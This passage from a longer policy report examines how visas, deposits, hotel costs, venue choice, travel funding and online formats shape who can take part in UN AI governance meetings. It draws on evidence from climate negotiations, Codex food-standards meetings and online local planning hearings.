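Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, a group of European countries that issue a common short-stay visa. Their consulates received more than 11.7 million applications in 2024, 13.6% more than the year before, according to the European Commission's *Visa applications reach 11.7 million in EU and Schengen associated countries* (2025). The Commission says that consulates consider the purpose of the trip, the applicant's means of support and whether the applicant intends to return home. The intention to return is the hardest to prove because it concerns future behaviour. As evidence, consulates look for a steady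 job, savings and family ties, which young, freelance or displaced people often lack.

*Tighter borders bar poor nations from summits*, an article from Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, describes the case of Roaa, a 24-year-old Sudanese climate activist who was due to lead meetings of young advocates at the UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2025. She had left Sudan when the civil war began in 2023 and was living in the Middle East. Her visa application included details of her job, university studies and finances, along with letters of support. It took nearly two months to prepare and cost her hundreds of dollars. Germany refused it in less than 48 hours on the grounds that she had not shown she would go home, and her appeal failed.

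Money from a sponsor doesn't guarantee a visa. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan HIV/AIDS advocate, raised about $4,000 for flights, a visa and a hotel to attend the 2024 International AIDS Conference in Munich. Three or four days before the conference, Germany told him it had refused the visa because it doubted his documents and his intention to leave. He had no time to appeal.

Visa processing times also keep some people away. Schengen rules let people apply up to six months ahead and normally give the consulate 15 days to decide, or up to 45 in difficult cases. An organiser who announces travel grants five weeks before a meeting leaves some winners too little time to get a visa, even if the consulate approves their applications. Refusals are also expensive. Context cites an estimate by the LAGO Collective, a British research group, that Africans paid about €60 million in 2024 for Schengen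 applications that consulates rejected.

The choice of host country within Europe may matter too. Indian citizens filed 1.15 million Schengen applications in 2025, and 15.8% did not lead to a visa, according to Business Today's *Schengen nations with worst approval rates in 2025* (2026). For applications to Slovenia, the figure was 46.1%. Slovenia may have received weaker applications, so the gap doesn't prove that its consulates are stricter. An organiser choosing between two European cities should still ask both governments for their figures.

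American law presumes that a visitor intends to stay, and the applicant has to persuade a consular officer otherwise, usually in a short interview. The US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* gives the share of visitor-visa applicants refused in the year to September 2025, leaving out those who later overcame a refusal. The table below shows these rates alongside two newer restrictions, a suspension of visitor visas and a refundable deposit.

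| Nationality | Refused, year to September 2025 | Visitor visas suspended in 2026 | Deposit required in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 74% | yes | yes |
| Kenya | 68% | no | no |
| Uganda | 58% | no | yes |
| Nigeria | 57% | yes | yes |
| Mozambique | 25% | no | yes |
| India | 22% | no | no |
| Brazil | 15% | no | no |
| South Africa | 12% | no | no |

Poverty alone doesn't explain these rates. Mozambique is much poorer than Kenya, yet its citizens were far more likely to get a visa, perhaps because fewer Mozambicans apply and those who do are better connected. The rates also cover everyone who applied to visit, including tourists and people visiting relatives, so a professor with an invitation from the UN may do better than average.

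A single step like this can outweigh all the others. In the invented example earlier, someone with an 80% chance at each of seven steps had a 21% chance of reaching the final text. With the average Kenyan's 32% chance at the visa step and the same 80% at the other six, that falls to 8%.

### New York under the current entry rules

Since 1 January 2026 the United States has suspended visitor visas for citizens of 38 countries and for people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. The US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026) lists them, along with Turkmenistan, where the suspension covers only immigrant visas. The 38 countries include 26 of Africa's 54 UN member states. In August a court struck down a separate freeze on immigrant visas, but the broader suspension was still in effect on 1 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'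 *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. Fonseca (2026), in *US Visa Curbs on Cubans Remain in Force*, reported that it still applied to Cuban tourists and students in early November.

Visitors from 50 countries, some of which are also under the suspension, must pay a deposit of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 if a consular officer finds them otherwise eligible for a visa. The officer sets the amount at the interview, according to the US State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026). A friend or employer may pay the deposit, and the government returns it if the visitor keeps to the terms, but sometimes not until the visa expires, which may be long after the trip.

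Sixteen more African countries are on the deposit list but not under the suspension. Citizens of the remaining twelve face neither restriction, but the United States refused more than half of visitor-visa applicants from seven of them. The other five, the Comoros, Egypt, Madagascar, Morocco and South Africa, had refusal rates below 50%.

Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Mozambique, would have to pay. The foundation that might have covered her flight and hotel would now also have to put down a deposit several times as large, which it would lose if she broke the terms. Many small foundations would rather fund four people from elsewhere.

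The rules are less strict for government officials. Full suspensions exempt certain diplomatic and official visas, and partial suspensions, such as Nigeria's, cover only visitor, student, exchange and immigrant visas. A Nigerian official with a diplomatic visa can therefore attend the Dialogue, but a Nigerian campaigner who needs a new visitor visa probably can't. The published rules have no general exception for people attending UN meetings on visitor visas, although US officials can make exceptions case by case. As a result, the African views presented in New York may come disproportionately from governments.

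Other exceptions favour people who are already well connected. The suspension doesn't apply to anyone who held a valid visa when it began, or to dual nationals who apply with a passport from a country that isn't on the list. Someone who regularly attends conferences may therefore get in when a first-time participant from the same organisation can't.

Official status doesn't guarantee entry either. PassBlue's *US Blocks VIPs From Iran and Russia* (2026) reports that visa problems kept Iran's foreign minister and a senior Russian official from a Security Council debate in May 2026. A UN spokesman said that, under its agreement with the UN, the United States should issue visas to everyone who needs to take part in UN activities at headquarters. AFP's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026) cites Iranian state media as saying that the United States refused visas in September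 to members of the Iranian president's delegation to the General Assembly. The Associated Press' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026) reports that a high-level Palestinian delegation was also refused, but that diplomats already accredited in New York could still represent the Palestinians. A government with a permanent office in the host city can still be represented when its visiting officials are refused visas, an option that a visiting campaigner lacks.

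### Geneva in June

Switzerland has no comparable list of barred nationalities, so a Nigerian or Senegalese campaigner could at least apply and be judged individually. The application might still fail for the same reasons Roaa's did, and visa refusals also kept people from the first Dialogue in Geneva.

The summit has one practical advantage over the Dialogue. In New York the UN invites people and the United States decides whether to admit them, and the American government has kept its distance from the Dialogue. In Geneva the Swiss government will both host the meeting and decide whom to admit to the country, so it could tell its consulates who is coming and ask them to decide on visas early. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* promises a meeting that includes academia and civil society as well as governments and companies. Whether the government sets a deadline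 for visa decisions would be a good test of that promise. After the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* called for dedicated visa and travel support.

Someone who hopes to attend both meetings has only 48 days between the end of the Dialogue and the start of the summit. A consulate normally needs the applicant's passport, so they may wait until after New York to apply for a Schengen visa. If the consulate then takes the full 45 days, they could run out of time.

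### The price of a bed in Belém

Brazil chose Belém, a city at the mouth of the Amazon, to host the November 2025 climate conference, COP30. The city had far too few hotel rooms. Some delegations received quotes of about $700 a night, while the UN's daily allowance for delegates from poorer countries was initially less than $150. Over twelve nights, a delegate paying that rate would be at least $6,600 short. Negotiators from poorer countries warned that they might have to cut their teams. Brazil hired cruise ships as floating hotels and set aside cheaper rooms for the poorest countries and small island states.

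High prices did not keep most poor countries from registering for COP30. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) counted more than 56,000 delegates on the provisional lists and found only four countries with no delegation: the United States, Afghanistan, Myanmar and San Marino. The American absence was a political decision. The lists record registrations, so they don't confirm that every delegation attended.

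But a large total can hide many small delegations, and the price of accommodation may determine how long people stay as well as whether they come. Someone who can afford only the first week of a two-week negotiation misses the part when ministers settle the text. Registration figures can also include people who never arrive. Vanuatu and Samoa registered teams for the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow but were then unable to send them, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP26?* (2021). Total attendance was 97% of provisional registrations, so the absence of those small teams made little difference to the total.

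An AI meeting is unlikely to repeat the Belém price spike. The Dialogue is far smaller than a COP, and both New York and Geneva have plenty of hotels. Hotels in both cities are normally expensive, though, and hotel bills for a two-day meeting are lower than for a COP mainly because the meeting is short. Adding preparatory days or side events for civil society would help people take part but would also raise their hotel bills.

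### What AI researchers tried

AI researchers ran into the visa problem years before diplomats began holding AI summits. In 2018, Canada refused visas to a number of African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in Montreal. It refused visas to more than a dozen the following year, when the conference was in Vancouver. Many had planned to attend a workshop run by Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. Some had papers to present.

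Another leading conference, ICLR, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly to avoid a repeat of these refusals. The choice drew objections because same-sex relations are illegal in Ethiopia. People whom Canada had turned away could have attended, but gay researchers would have taken a legal risk by going. The pandemic forced the meeting online, and ICLR first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali.

In 2025 NeurIPS tried a second site, letting researchers present in Mexico City instead of at the main conference in San Diego. This suits a research conference quite well, since a paper counts the same wherever its author presents it. But participants at the smaller site miss chance meetings with people at the larger one, and many Africans need a visa for Mexico too.

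A second site would do less for the Dialogue, where the co-chairs write the summary and much of the persuasion happens in corridors. If the co-chairs and most ambassadors were in New York, a campaigner at a second site in Nairobi could attend and perhaps speak, but would have little chance to suggest wording to them in person. The second site would matter more if each site had one co-chair and both had to approve the summary.

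### Does rotation help?

Moving a meeting around helps people near each new venue and makes the journey longer for others. The United Arab Emirates will host the AI summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Abu Dhabi is about 1,600 miles closer to Nairobi than Geneva is, and about 2,900 miles further from Bogotá. On the climate estimate for developing countries, Kenya's delegation would be about 6% larger and Colombia's about 9% smaller. Same-sex relations are illegal in the Emirates and protest is tightly restricted, so some campaigners who could safely speak in Geneva may stay at home.

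The case for rotation is that it stops the same people from missing out every time. A campaigner who can never enter the host country can't build up the contacts and knowledge of procedure that make later meetings easier. Without deliberate rotation, a field can end up holding almost all its meetings in richer countries. A 2021 review in *BMJ Global Health*, cited by Context, covered more than 100 health conferences over three decades and found that only 4% took place in poorer countries. The International AIDS Society has changed its choice of host cities since many delegates failed to get visas for its 2022 conference in Canada, although Linda still missed its 2024 conference in Munich.

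People from the Global South may need a sponsor even to attend a meeting held there. A flight to New Delhi from Accra or Lima is hardly cheaper than one to Geneva. When the AI summit was held in New Delhi in 2026, the Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders to it from the Global South.

Rotation also depends on who offers to host. The COP is supposed to rotate among the UN's five regions, but Kaya and Schofield note that in practice countries volunteer. The poorest rarely can, since a host needs a conference centre, security and thousands of hotel rooms. The AI summits have no published rule, and the Global Network Initiative has asked for clarity on how governments choose future hosts.

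Researchers don't yet know whether a change of venue alters the final text. Kaya and Schofield measured only the size of delegations and left the link to outcomes for future research. The AI summits can't settle this because the host and agenda changed along with the location. A convincing study would follow the same countries through many rounds of one negotiation and check whether more of their proposals survived when the venue was close to home. It would also have to account for governments volunteering to host when they care about the result.

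The Dialogue meets alongside UN conferences in Geneva or New York, as Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains, so a meeting in Nairobi or Bangkok would probably need a new General Assembly decision. Under current entry rules, meeting in New York makes it easier for small governments to be represented but harder for campaigners from many of the same countries to attend.

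## Does paying for travel give poorer countries more influence?

For decades, governments have paid into a common fund that brings delegates from poorer countries to the UN climate talks, so travel funding has a much longer record there than at any AI meeting. The fund has helped governments attend, but it is much harder to tell whether it has changed the agreements, partly because researchers have counted delegates far more often than they have studied what they achieved.

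### What the climate fund pays for

The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) runs the Trust Fund for Participation in the UNFCCC Process. This participation trust fund pools money to pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend negotiations. A country qualifies if its income per head is below a set limit. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) reports that the fund covers two delegates from each qualifying country to the yearly conference, or three if the country is a small island developing state or one of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest.

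When the climate fund pays for travel, the delegate's government decides whom to send. Applicants for the foundation fellowship at the first AI Dialogue had to describe their concerns to the donor, but donors to the climate fund have no say over individual delegates. However, the fund can't help a campaigner whom the government doesn't want to send. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed considerably among state delegations. The fund can't account for all of that change, since it pays for two or three delegates per country and some poor countries now register hundreds. Among observers from non-governmental organisations, 55% to 68% at recent negotiations still came from developed countries, which have only about 15% of the world's people.

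Paying for travel probably makes more difference at the interim technical sessions in Bonn each June, which attract less attention than the main conference. *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) cites counts showing that Guinea registered 398 delegates for the 2015 conference in Paris and two for the next session in Bonn, while Côte d'Ivoire went from 338 to two. In the paper's own data on 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less, an average of 27 sent nobody to an interim session, compared with 13 for the main conference. Klöck and colleagues note that many governments could not attend the interim sessions at all without the fund.

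Because donors give voluntarily, the secretariat can't be sure how many tickets it can buy. It confirmed a $2.2 million shortfall the month before the 2024 conference in Baku (The Japan Times, 2024). UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026) shows that the secretariat budgeted €13.5 million for the fund over those two years and spent €8.8 million, or 65%. It spent nearly all its core budget, to which every government is supposed to contribute, over the same period.

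By 15 May 2026, 24 days before the June session in Bonn, the fund had received only $51,680, all of it from Australia, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). By 30 June the total had reached $1.89 million, from Australia, Germany and Austria, according to a later UNFCCC list (2026). Money left over from earlier years may have paid for the June flights. But if a secretariat doesn't know when the next contribution will arrive, it may confirm some tickets too late for delegates to get visas.

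### How many delegates are enough?

Drawing on earlier research, Klöck and colleagues estimate that a government needs about 15 delegates to take a full part in a climate conference. They think that many people could cover every relevant meeting, attend some side events, talk to campaigners and journalists, and still get some rest. In a survey of negotiators from small island states, 41% thought their country should send four or five people and 34.5% said six to ten. One negotiator from a least developed country put the minimum at ten. UNfairplay (2011), a project by youth delegates and volunteers who questioned 39 negotiators, reported that even delegations of about 17 people struggled to take a full part.

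This is weak evidence for a precise threshold, and Klöck and colleagues call it a rough estimate. At least three-quarters of the island negotiators asked for ten people or fewer, but people used to working in a team of three may not think to ask for a much larger one.

A larger team can cover more of the meetings that run at the same time. At the 2014 conference in Lima, one researcher counted at least 17 meetings going on at once, not including closed sessions or side events. If each delegate can sit in one meeting, three delegates can cover 18% of the 17 and fifteen can cover 88%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for six meetings, the limit the UNFCCC was trying to keep to in 2010.

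| Delegates | Share of 17 parallel meetings covered | Share of 6 parallel meetings covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 3 | 18% | 50% |
| 12 | 71% | 100% |
| 15 | 88% | 100% |

A country that cares about only four of the 17 meetings is better off than these percentages suggest. But the calculation doesn't account for fatigue. The last session of the 2019 conference overran by more than 40 hours. A large delegation can work through the night in shifts, while a team of three gets steadily more tired, and a delegate with a fixed return flight may miss the end.

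At the eight conferences from 2015 to 2023, 31 parties averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105, more than half of all parties to the convention, had 15 or fewer at least once. Small delegations seem to have become less common. Around 70 parties sent 15 or fewer delegates to each conference from 2016 to 2019, but only 16 did so in Dubai in 2023. Some delegations are still very small. In Baku in 2024, Nicaragua had two delegates and the host, Azerbaijan, had 1,130, according to Klöck and colleagues.

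Some rich countries also send small delegations. Klöck and colleagues ranked countries by average delegation size and compared that ranking with rankings by income and population. The correlation was 0.38 for income and 0.52 for population, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Rich Liechtenstein sent five people on average, while the very poor Democratic Republic of the Congo sent 298. Tuvalu, with about 11,000 inhabitants, sent 26.

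Other countries' delegations have also grown, so a fixed number of funded tickets helps less than it used to. The average delegation had six or seven members in the late 1990s and 61 between 2015 and 2023. Three people would have been nearly half of an average delegation in the first period, but only 5% in the second.

Klöck and colleagues calculate that the fund would have to at least quadruple its support to bring poorer countries close to 15 delegates. Quadrupling it would give the least developed countries and small islands 12 funded delegates each, and other eligible countries eight each. If costs rose in proportion, this would take about €26 million more over two years, or about 12% of the secretariat's total spending in 2024 and 2025. Klöck and colleagues think an increase on that scale is very unlikely.

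Concentrating travel funding on governments that send small teams would be cheaper. Nine more tickets would more than triple Eritrea's delegation, which averages four people, but would make little difference to the Congolese one. But a government that knows it will get more tickets if it sends fewer people has a reason to stop paying for its own delegates.

### Do bigger delegations get more of what they want?

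Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, tested this directly. His team interviewed delegates from 56 countries, the EU and an adviser to the least developed countries, and asked each where their side stood on eight issues, such as emission targets and who should pay for adaptation to climate change. He then compared these positions with the agreements that governments reached in Cancún in December 2010. For each country and issue, the score was

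$$\text{success} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{|\text{position} - \text{outcome}|}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right)$$

On adaptation finance, for instance, 0 stood for voluntary payments by the private sector and 100 for compulsory payments of around $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. In a hypothetical case where the outcome was 60 and a country had asked for 90, the country missed by 30 points out of a possible 60, so it scores 50.

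Weiler obtained 382 of these scores and looked for traits associated with high ones. Delegation size made almost no difference once he controlled for the size of the economy. In his main model, each extra delegate was associated with 0.01 more points out of 100. Twelve extra delegates, the difference between a team of three and a team of fifteen, would add about a tenth of a point, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way. The predicted score for the largest economy was more than 30 points higher than for the smallest, other things being equal. Without the control for the economy, larger delegations appeared to do better, probably because rich countries send more people.

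This seriously challenges the idea that paying for more people to travel increases influence, but it doesn't settle the question for the smallest teams. The smallest delegation in Weiler's data had five members, so the study doesn't cover increases from zero to two or from two to five, which is where travel funding operates. He also assumes that every additional delegate has the same effect, but a fourth delegate who can attend the meeting on finance surely helps a country more than a hundred-and-fourth.

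The scores also measure how closely the outcome matched what a country wanted, which is different from influence. A country that wanted roughly what most others wanted would score well even if its delegates had done nothing. On a version of the score that gives more weight to the issues each country raised most often, New Zealand came top with 95, while the United States got 15, below Ethiopia's 63 and Samoa's 30. Samoa is unlikely to have twice the influence of the United States. As Weiler points out, the Cancún agreements set collective goals, so a powerful country could fail to get what it wanted in the text and then contribute little in practice.

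In the main model, moving ten points further from the average position lowered a country's success by about nine points. Part of this effect is built into the measure, because a compromise tends to land near the average. But it matters for any forum that looks for common ground, because a country with unusual needs may pay for a full delegation and still not find those needs in the text. Greater vulnerability to climate change raised success, by about 16 points between the least and most vulnerable countries. Weiler suggests that vulnerability can give small island states a moral authority in the talks that their economies could not.

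### Being in the right room

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the United States had 194 delegates and China 233, while Chad had ten and Haiti seven. Lefstad and Paavola (2023) argue in *The evolution of climate justice claims in global climate change negotiations* that poorer countries could not follow or influence all the parallel talks. They also report that the United States, China, India, South Africa and Brazil wrote the main text, and that the other governments had an hour to read it during the closing session. A larger delegation would not necessarily have given Haiti a part in the drafting.

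Those other governments still had some power. UN climate decisions need consensus, and the conference "noted" the Copenhagen text instead of adopting it. Under consensus rules, a small delegation with one person in the room can help stop a decision if its government can withstand pressure from larger ones, but it has a much harder time getting a new idea accepted.

Kuwait and Papua New Guinea sent delegations of almost the same size to the yearly climate conferences between 1995 and 2019, averaging 20 and 22 people in Klöck and Castro's data. In Copenhagen, Papua New Guinea proposed that governments take decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the president of the conference only took note of the proposal. In Katowice in 2018, Kuwait joined the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia in refusing to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, and they prevailed against the majority.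 Kuwait had powerful allies and only had to object, whereas Papua New Guinea was trying to change the rule that makes objections so effective.

Lefstad and Paavola classified what governments and campaigners said at four conferences, in Copenhagen, Warsaw (2013), Paris (2015) and Katowice, by the idea of justice behind each statement. They used summaries of the negotiations and documents from campaign groups. The press release for their study, *UN climate meetings organized in a way that benefits richer, larger countries* (2023), mentions fifteen conferences, but the article covers only these four. By Paris, appeals to a fair global sharing of burdens dominated the speeches. The Paris Agreement's preamble notes that climate justice is important "for some", but the binding part relies on market mechanisms that many poorer countries had criticised.

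The poorer countries' values therefore entered the record without having much effect on the rules. This is strong evidence that countries can have a voice without having much influence, but weaker evidence that delegation size affects influence. Lefstad and Paavola did not test that link statistically, and the countries with the most delegates in their examples also had the largest economies, so economic power alone could explain the same events.

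Better data on how actively countries take part in climate talks may be coming. Tarlea, Castro and colleagues, in *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations?*, have built an index of each country's activity at every yearly conference from 1995 to 2023, based on spoken interventions, written submissions, leadership roles and press briefings. They expect larger delegations to be more active, and expect experienced negotiators who keep coming back to make small countries more visible. Their conference abstract gives these hypotheses but no results. The index measures how much countries say and do in the talks, so someone would still have to check whether more active countries have more influence on the text.

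### What small delegations do instead

A long list of delegates may contain few negotiators. Kenya once registered 765 people and explained that only 51 were negotiators or otherwise "essential", according to Daily Maverick. The rest of a large delegation may be security staff, business people, journalists or campaigners attending on government badges. At Kenya's ratio, a country would need to register 225 people to have 15 working on the texts, so some countries above the 15-person threshold probably don't have 15 negotiators. Weiler too counted everyone on the official lists, which may be one reason he found so little effect.

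Negotiators' training and language also affect their influence, and paying for travel changes neither. IIED, a research institute in London, helps to train negotiators from the least developed countries. Its *Supporting new LDC negotiators in the UN climate negotiations*, by a former negotiator, describes these delegates struggling with the jargon of the talks, usually in a language that isn't their first. Zhao's *Built to Fail* (2025) describes interviews by Danielle Falzon, a sociologist at Rutgers University, with many negotiators from rich and poor countries. Falzon calls the advantage of the better-placed delegations "institutional privilege" and argues that training and language put some delegates ahead before the talks begin.

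Small states compensate for having few delegates in several ways. Some recruit advisers from universities, campaign groups or think tanks, and in a few cases such an adviser has been the whole delegation. Others send the same people year after year. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands have spent a lot of money on keeping one team together, so that their negotiators know the history of each text and the other countries' negotiators. Researchers partly attribute Saudi Arabia's unusual influence to its long-serving lead negotiator, though its oil must also contribute.

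Klöck and Castro looked for these strategies in the participant lists of 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019. Among developing countries, small delegations to the yearly conferences had a higher share of people who had attended the previous meeting, and the most experienced teams were tiny. Outside advisers were most common in delegations from the least developed countries and small islands, especially those with about ten government members. But the patterns were noisy, because one retirement can wipe out the experience of a two-person team.

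Percentages can also make small teams look more experienced than they are. If two out of three delegates return, continuity is 67%. If 20 out of 60 return, it is only 33%, but the larger delegation has ten times as many people who remember last year's argument. Klöck and Castro found that small countries use these strategies, but they did not measure influence, so their data don't show how well the strategies work.

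Coalitions are the most direct answer to the timetable problem. Six countries with three delegates each could cover all 17 parallel meetings between them. The small island states negotiate as a group, and so do the least developed countries. The islands' greatest success could not have come from a single conference, however well funded. Their alliance proposed a mechanism for losses caused by climate change in 1991, and governments did not set one up until 2013, in Warsaw.

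The drawback of pooling delegates is that each member gets a compromise. The joint position of the least developed countries can obscure the interests of individual members, according to a study by IIED. Members also need staff to negotiate within the group, so inequalities between them can reappear there.

Funding could also support these strategies by paying for the same negotiator to attend for several years, for group meetings beforehand, or for helping junior delegates learn the job. IIED's *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) reports that thirteen early-career negotiators took part in the 2024 talks with the institute's support and moved into formal leadership roles on subjects such as technology and carbon markets. IIED is describing its own programme and has no comparison group, so some of them might have reached these roles anyway. Still, a leadership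 role gives a delegate a say in how a discussion proceeds, which attendance alone does not.

### Fewer meetings or smaller delegations

Organisers can also reduce the number of delegates a country needs by running fewer meetings at once. If only six meetings ran at once, a three-person team could cover half of them. With 17, the same coverage would take nine people. Keeping to the old six-meeting target would therefore do about as much for a small country's coverage as tripling its travel grant, and would also help small rich countries.

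Klöck and colleagues want governments to shorten the agenda, remove overlaps and move some technical work to online meetings between conferences. Shortening the agenda is risky because somebody has to choose what to cut. Cutting items that had made no progress for ten years, for example, could have removed the islands' proposal on losses from climate change in 2001. Shorter agendas would help small countries most if those countries could veto the removal of their own items.

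The more radical option is to cap the size of delegations. Lefstad calls for this in the press release, for both countries and organisations. Klöck and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit a conference to around 5,000 technical negotiators, or about 25 per party if governments shared the places equally. They doubt that governments would accept a maximum at present.

A cap on delegation size might also achieve less than hoped. It would trim Brazil's delegation without adding anyone to Nicaragua's. Large governments would keep their best negotiators and could have specialists at home read drafts overnight, while people who attend on spare government badges, such as young campaigners, might be the first to lose their places. Small countries would benefit mainly if fewer delegates led to fewer simultaneous meetings, but organisers could limit those directly.

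### From plane tickets to preparation at home

Food standards offer a closer parallel to the technical committees on AI. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO), writes international standards on matters such as additives and pesticide residues. From 2004 to 2015, a fund run by the two agencies paid for more than 2,300 participants to attend Codex meetings, or roughly 190 a year. Its successor shifted the emphasis to building capacity at home, so that countries have people who can prepare a position before a meeting.

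The change makes sense because a committee that sets a limit for a contaminant relies on measurements. A delegate whose country has never tested its own crops can object to the proposed number but can't easily suggest a better one. The total of 2,300 participants doesn't show how often funded delegates were in that position. To judge the fund's influence, an evaluator would need to compare the delegates' comments with the final standards and check whether their governments kept attending after the grants stopped.

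An AI standards committee would treat an unprepared delegate much the same way. Suppose the committee is writing a test for speech recognition, and Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Nampula, wants the test to include Makhuwa, a language many of her listeners speak. A grant could get her to the meeting, but to persuade the engineers she would also need recordings, error rates and someone who can explain them.

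Paying for travel could still help at the UN's AI Dialogue, where at least 30 governments sent no delegation in 2026. One participant estimated that it costs €2,500 for an African to travel to Geneva. At that price, sending three delegates from each of 30 countries would cost €225,000, less than 3% of what the climate fund spent in two years. Three people could also cover much more of a two-day meeting than of a climate conference. But they would have less power. A delegate at a climate conference can object to a text and perhaps stop it, while delegates at the Dialogue could only try to persuade the co-chairs.

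## What changes when a meeting goes online or adds interpretation?

A video link could spare Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Mozambique, the flight, the visa and the deposit. What she could do from Nampula would depend on the kind of access she got. A webcast would let her watch. If the organisers also let her speak, she could make a statement that went into the record like anyone else's. To negotiate, she would also have to follow a draft as it changed, answer objections within minutes and sound out governments in private. Organisers tend to call all three "remote participation", but a format that lets thousands more people watch may not help anyone negotiate.

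### A bigger audience

The clearest figures on attendance come from scientific conferences. Skiles and colleagues (2022), in *Conference demographics and footprint changed by virtual platforms*, compared in-person meetings with online ones held during the pandemic. The study included ICLR's 2020 meeting, which had been planned for Addis Ababa, and conferences on astronomy, membranes and photonics, as Blumenthal (2021) explains in *Can Virtual Academic Conferences Makes STEM Fields More Inclusive?*.

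When conferences moved online, attendance by women rose by 60% to 260%, according to Small Pond Science's *If your society is serious about diversity, equity, and inclusion* (2022). Students' share of the audience more than doubled, and attendance from universities that mainly teach undergraduates rose by up to 157%.

The figure for women is a head count, so it can rise without any change in their share of attendance. If a conference of 200 women and 800 men grows to 400 women and 1,600 men, the number of women doubles but their share stays at 20%. The student figure is a share, so it does show a change in the makeup of the audience. Skiles and colleagues suggest that lower costs and lighter personal burdens explain the improvement. They also think online networking and poster sessions need more work before the format is widely accepted.

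Political meetings also grew when they moved online. About 5,800 delegates took part in the online UN climate talks of June 2021, 71% more than the 3,400 at the equivalent session in Bonn two years earlier, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2021 Sessions of the UNFCCC Subsidiary Bodies* (2021). However, the online count doesn't distinguish people who logged in for ten minutes from those who stayed for all three weeks.

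Even watching a meeting online requires a decent connection and free time. When UNfairplay asked 39 climate delegates in 2010 whether they used the UN's webcasts, 45% said yes and 47% said no. Delegates from small islands and the poorest countries often blamed slow internet. Others had no time to watch hours of video that they couldn't search, and a few had never heard of the webcasts. UNfairplay proposed publishing transcripts, which load quickly and let a reader jump to the right paragraph. Transcripts were expensive to produce in 2011, but software can now produce a rough one very cheaply.

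### The same people at the microphone

A larger audience doesn't necessarily change who speaks. Local meetings in the United States drew large audiences when they went online in 2020. Hundreds of people watched the city council of Falcon Heights, Minnesota, debate a ban on front-yard vegetable gardens, according to the Star Tribune's *Online meetings spark greater civic engagement*. The best evidence on what people said at such meetings comes from Massachusetts.

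Planning and zoning boards there hold public meetings before they decide whether a developer may build more than one home on a site. Many towns record the name and address of everyone who comments, so researchers can look the speakers up in voter and property records. Einstein, Glick and Palmer had done this for in-person meetings in 97 cities and towns. After the boards moved online, *Still Muted* (Einstein, Glick and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise in the same places, matching 798 people who had commented between March and September 2020 to the voter file. Most of the towns used Zoom, and nearly half let people phone in.

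The online commenters were more likely than voters in general to be white (by 13 percentage points), over 50 (22 points) and homeowners (25 points). The gaps at in-person meetings had been very similar. Support for the new housing was also similar, at 13% online and 14% in person. Among online participants, 61% opposed it and the rest were neutral. However, women were over-represented among supporters online, whereas in person they had leaned towards opposition.

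The researchers didn't ask other residents about the same projects. A rough comparison is a 2010 referendum in which about 58% of Massachusetts voters chose to keep a state law that helps developers of affordable housing get permission to build. The difference between the two figures is very large, though they don't measure quite the same thing, because people can favour such housing in general and still object to the block next door.

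Quotas for age or home ownership would not have closed the gap between commenters and referendum voters. Einstein and colleagues broke the comments down by home ownership, race, gender and party, and support never exceeded 21% in any group. Reweighting the comments by any one of those traits therefore couldn't lift overall support above 21%. If the referendum is any guide, people who comment on a building differ in opinion from neighbours of the same age or race who stay silent, and demographic quotas don't correct for that difference.

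Einstein and colleagues conclude that Zoom made so little difference because practical barriers are not the main cause of unequal participation. People also have to be interested and believe that speaking will achieve something. Going online also did not shorten the meetings, which can run for three hours. The researchers caution that the gaps might have narrowed later, because the pandemic hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents hardest, who already spoke least, and campaign groups had had only a few months to learn how to mobilise people online.

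This result applies most directly to AI consultations that anyone can answer online, where interest largely decides who comments. It applies less well to the UN's AI Dialogue, because the Massachusetts town hall was a short drive away, whereas fares and visa refusals keep out people who already want to attend the Dialogue. Remote speaking would help Amélia, who wants to take part, but it wouldn't recruit listeners who have never heard of the Dialogue or who doubt that anyone in New York cares what they think.

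Standards committees fall somewhere in between. If a campaign group replaced four of the six trips in the earlier estimate with video meetings, it would save €10,000 but few working days.

### Negotiating through a screen

The climate talks of June 2021 were the first formal UN climate negotiations held online. Evans and Gabbatiss (2021) report in *UN climate talks* that delegates met on Microsoft Teams, and that the organisers extended the usual two weeks to three because people can't work as long each day on video. Over 80 informal sessions covered 22 agenda items. Delegates took no formal decisions, and according to Schulz (2021), in *It's got to be virtual and in person*, there was broad agreement beforehand that none would be possible in this format. Instead, the people running each discussion wrote notes with no formal status.

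IIED surveyed the 46 least developed countries in November 2020, and more than half replied. Of those, 90% said poor internet access had affected their ability to take part in virtual meetings, according to *Challenges for climate diplomacy during a pandemic*. Some delegates could not attend any relevant meeting, and others had to withdraw from UN climate committees.

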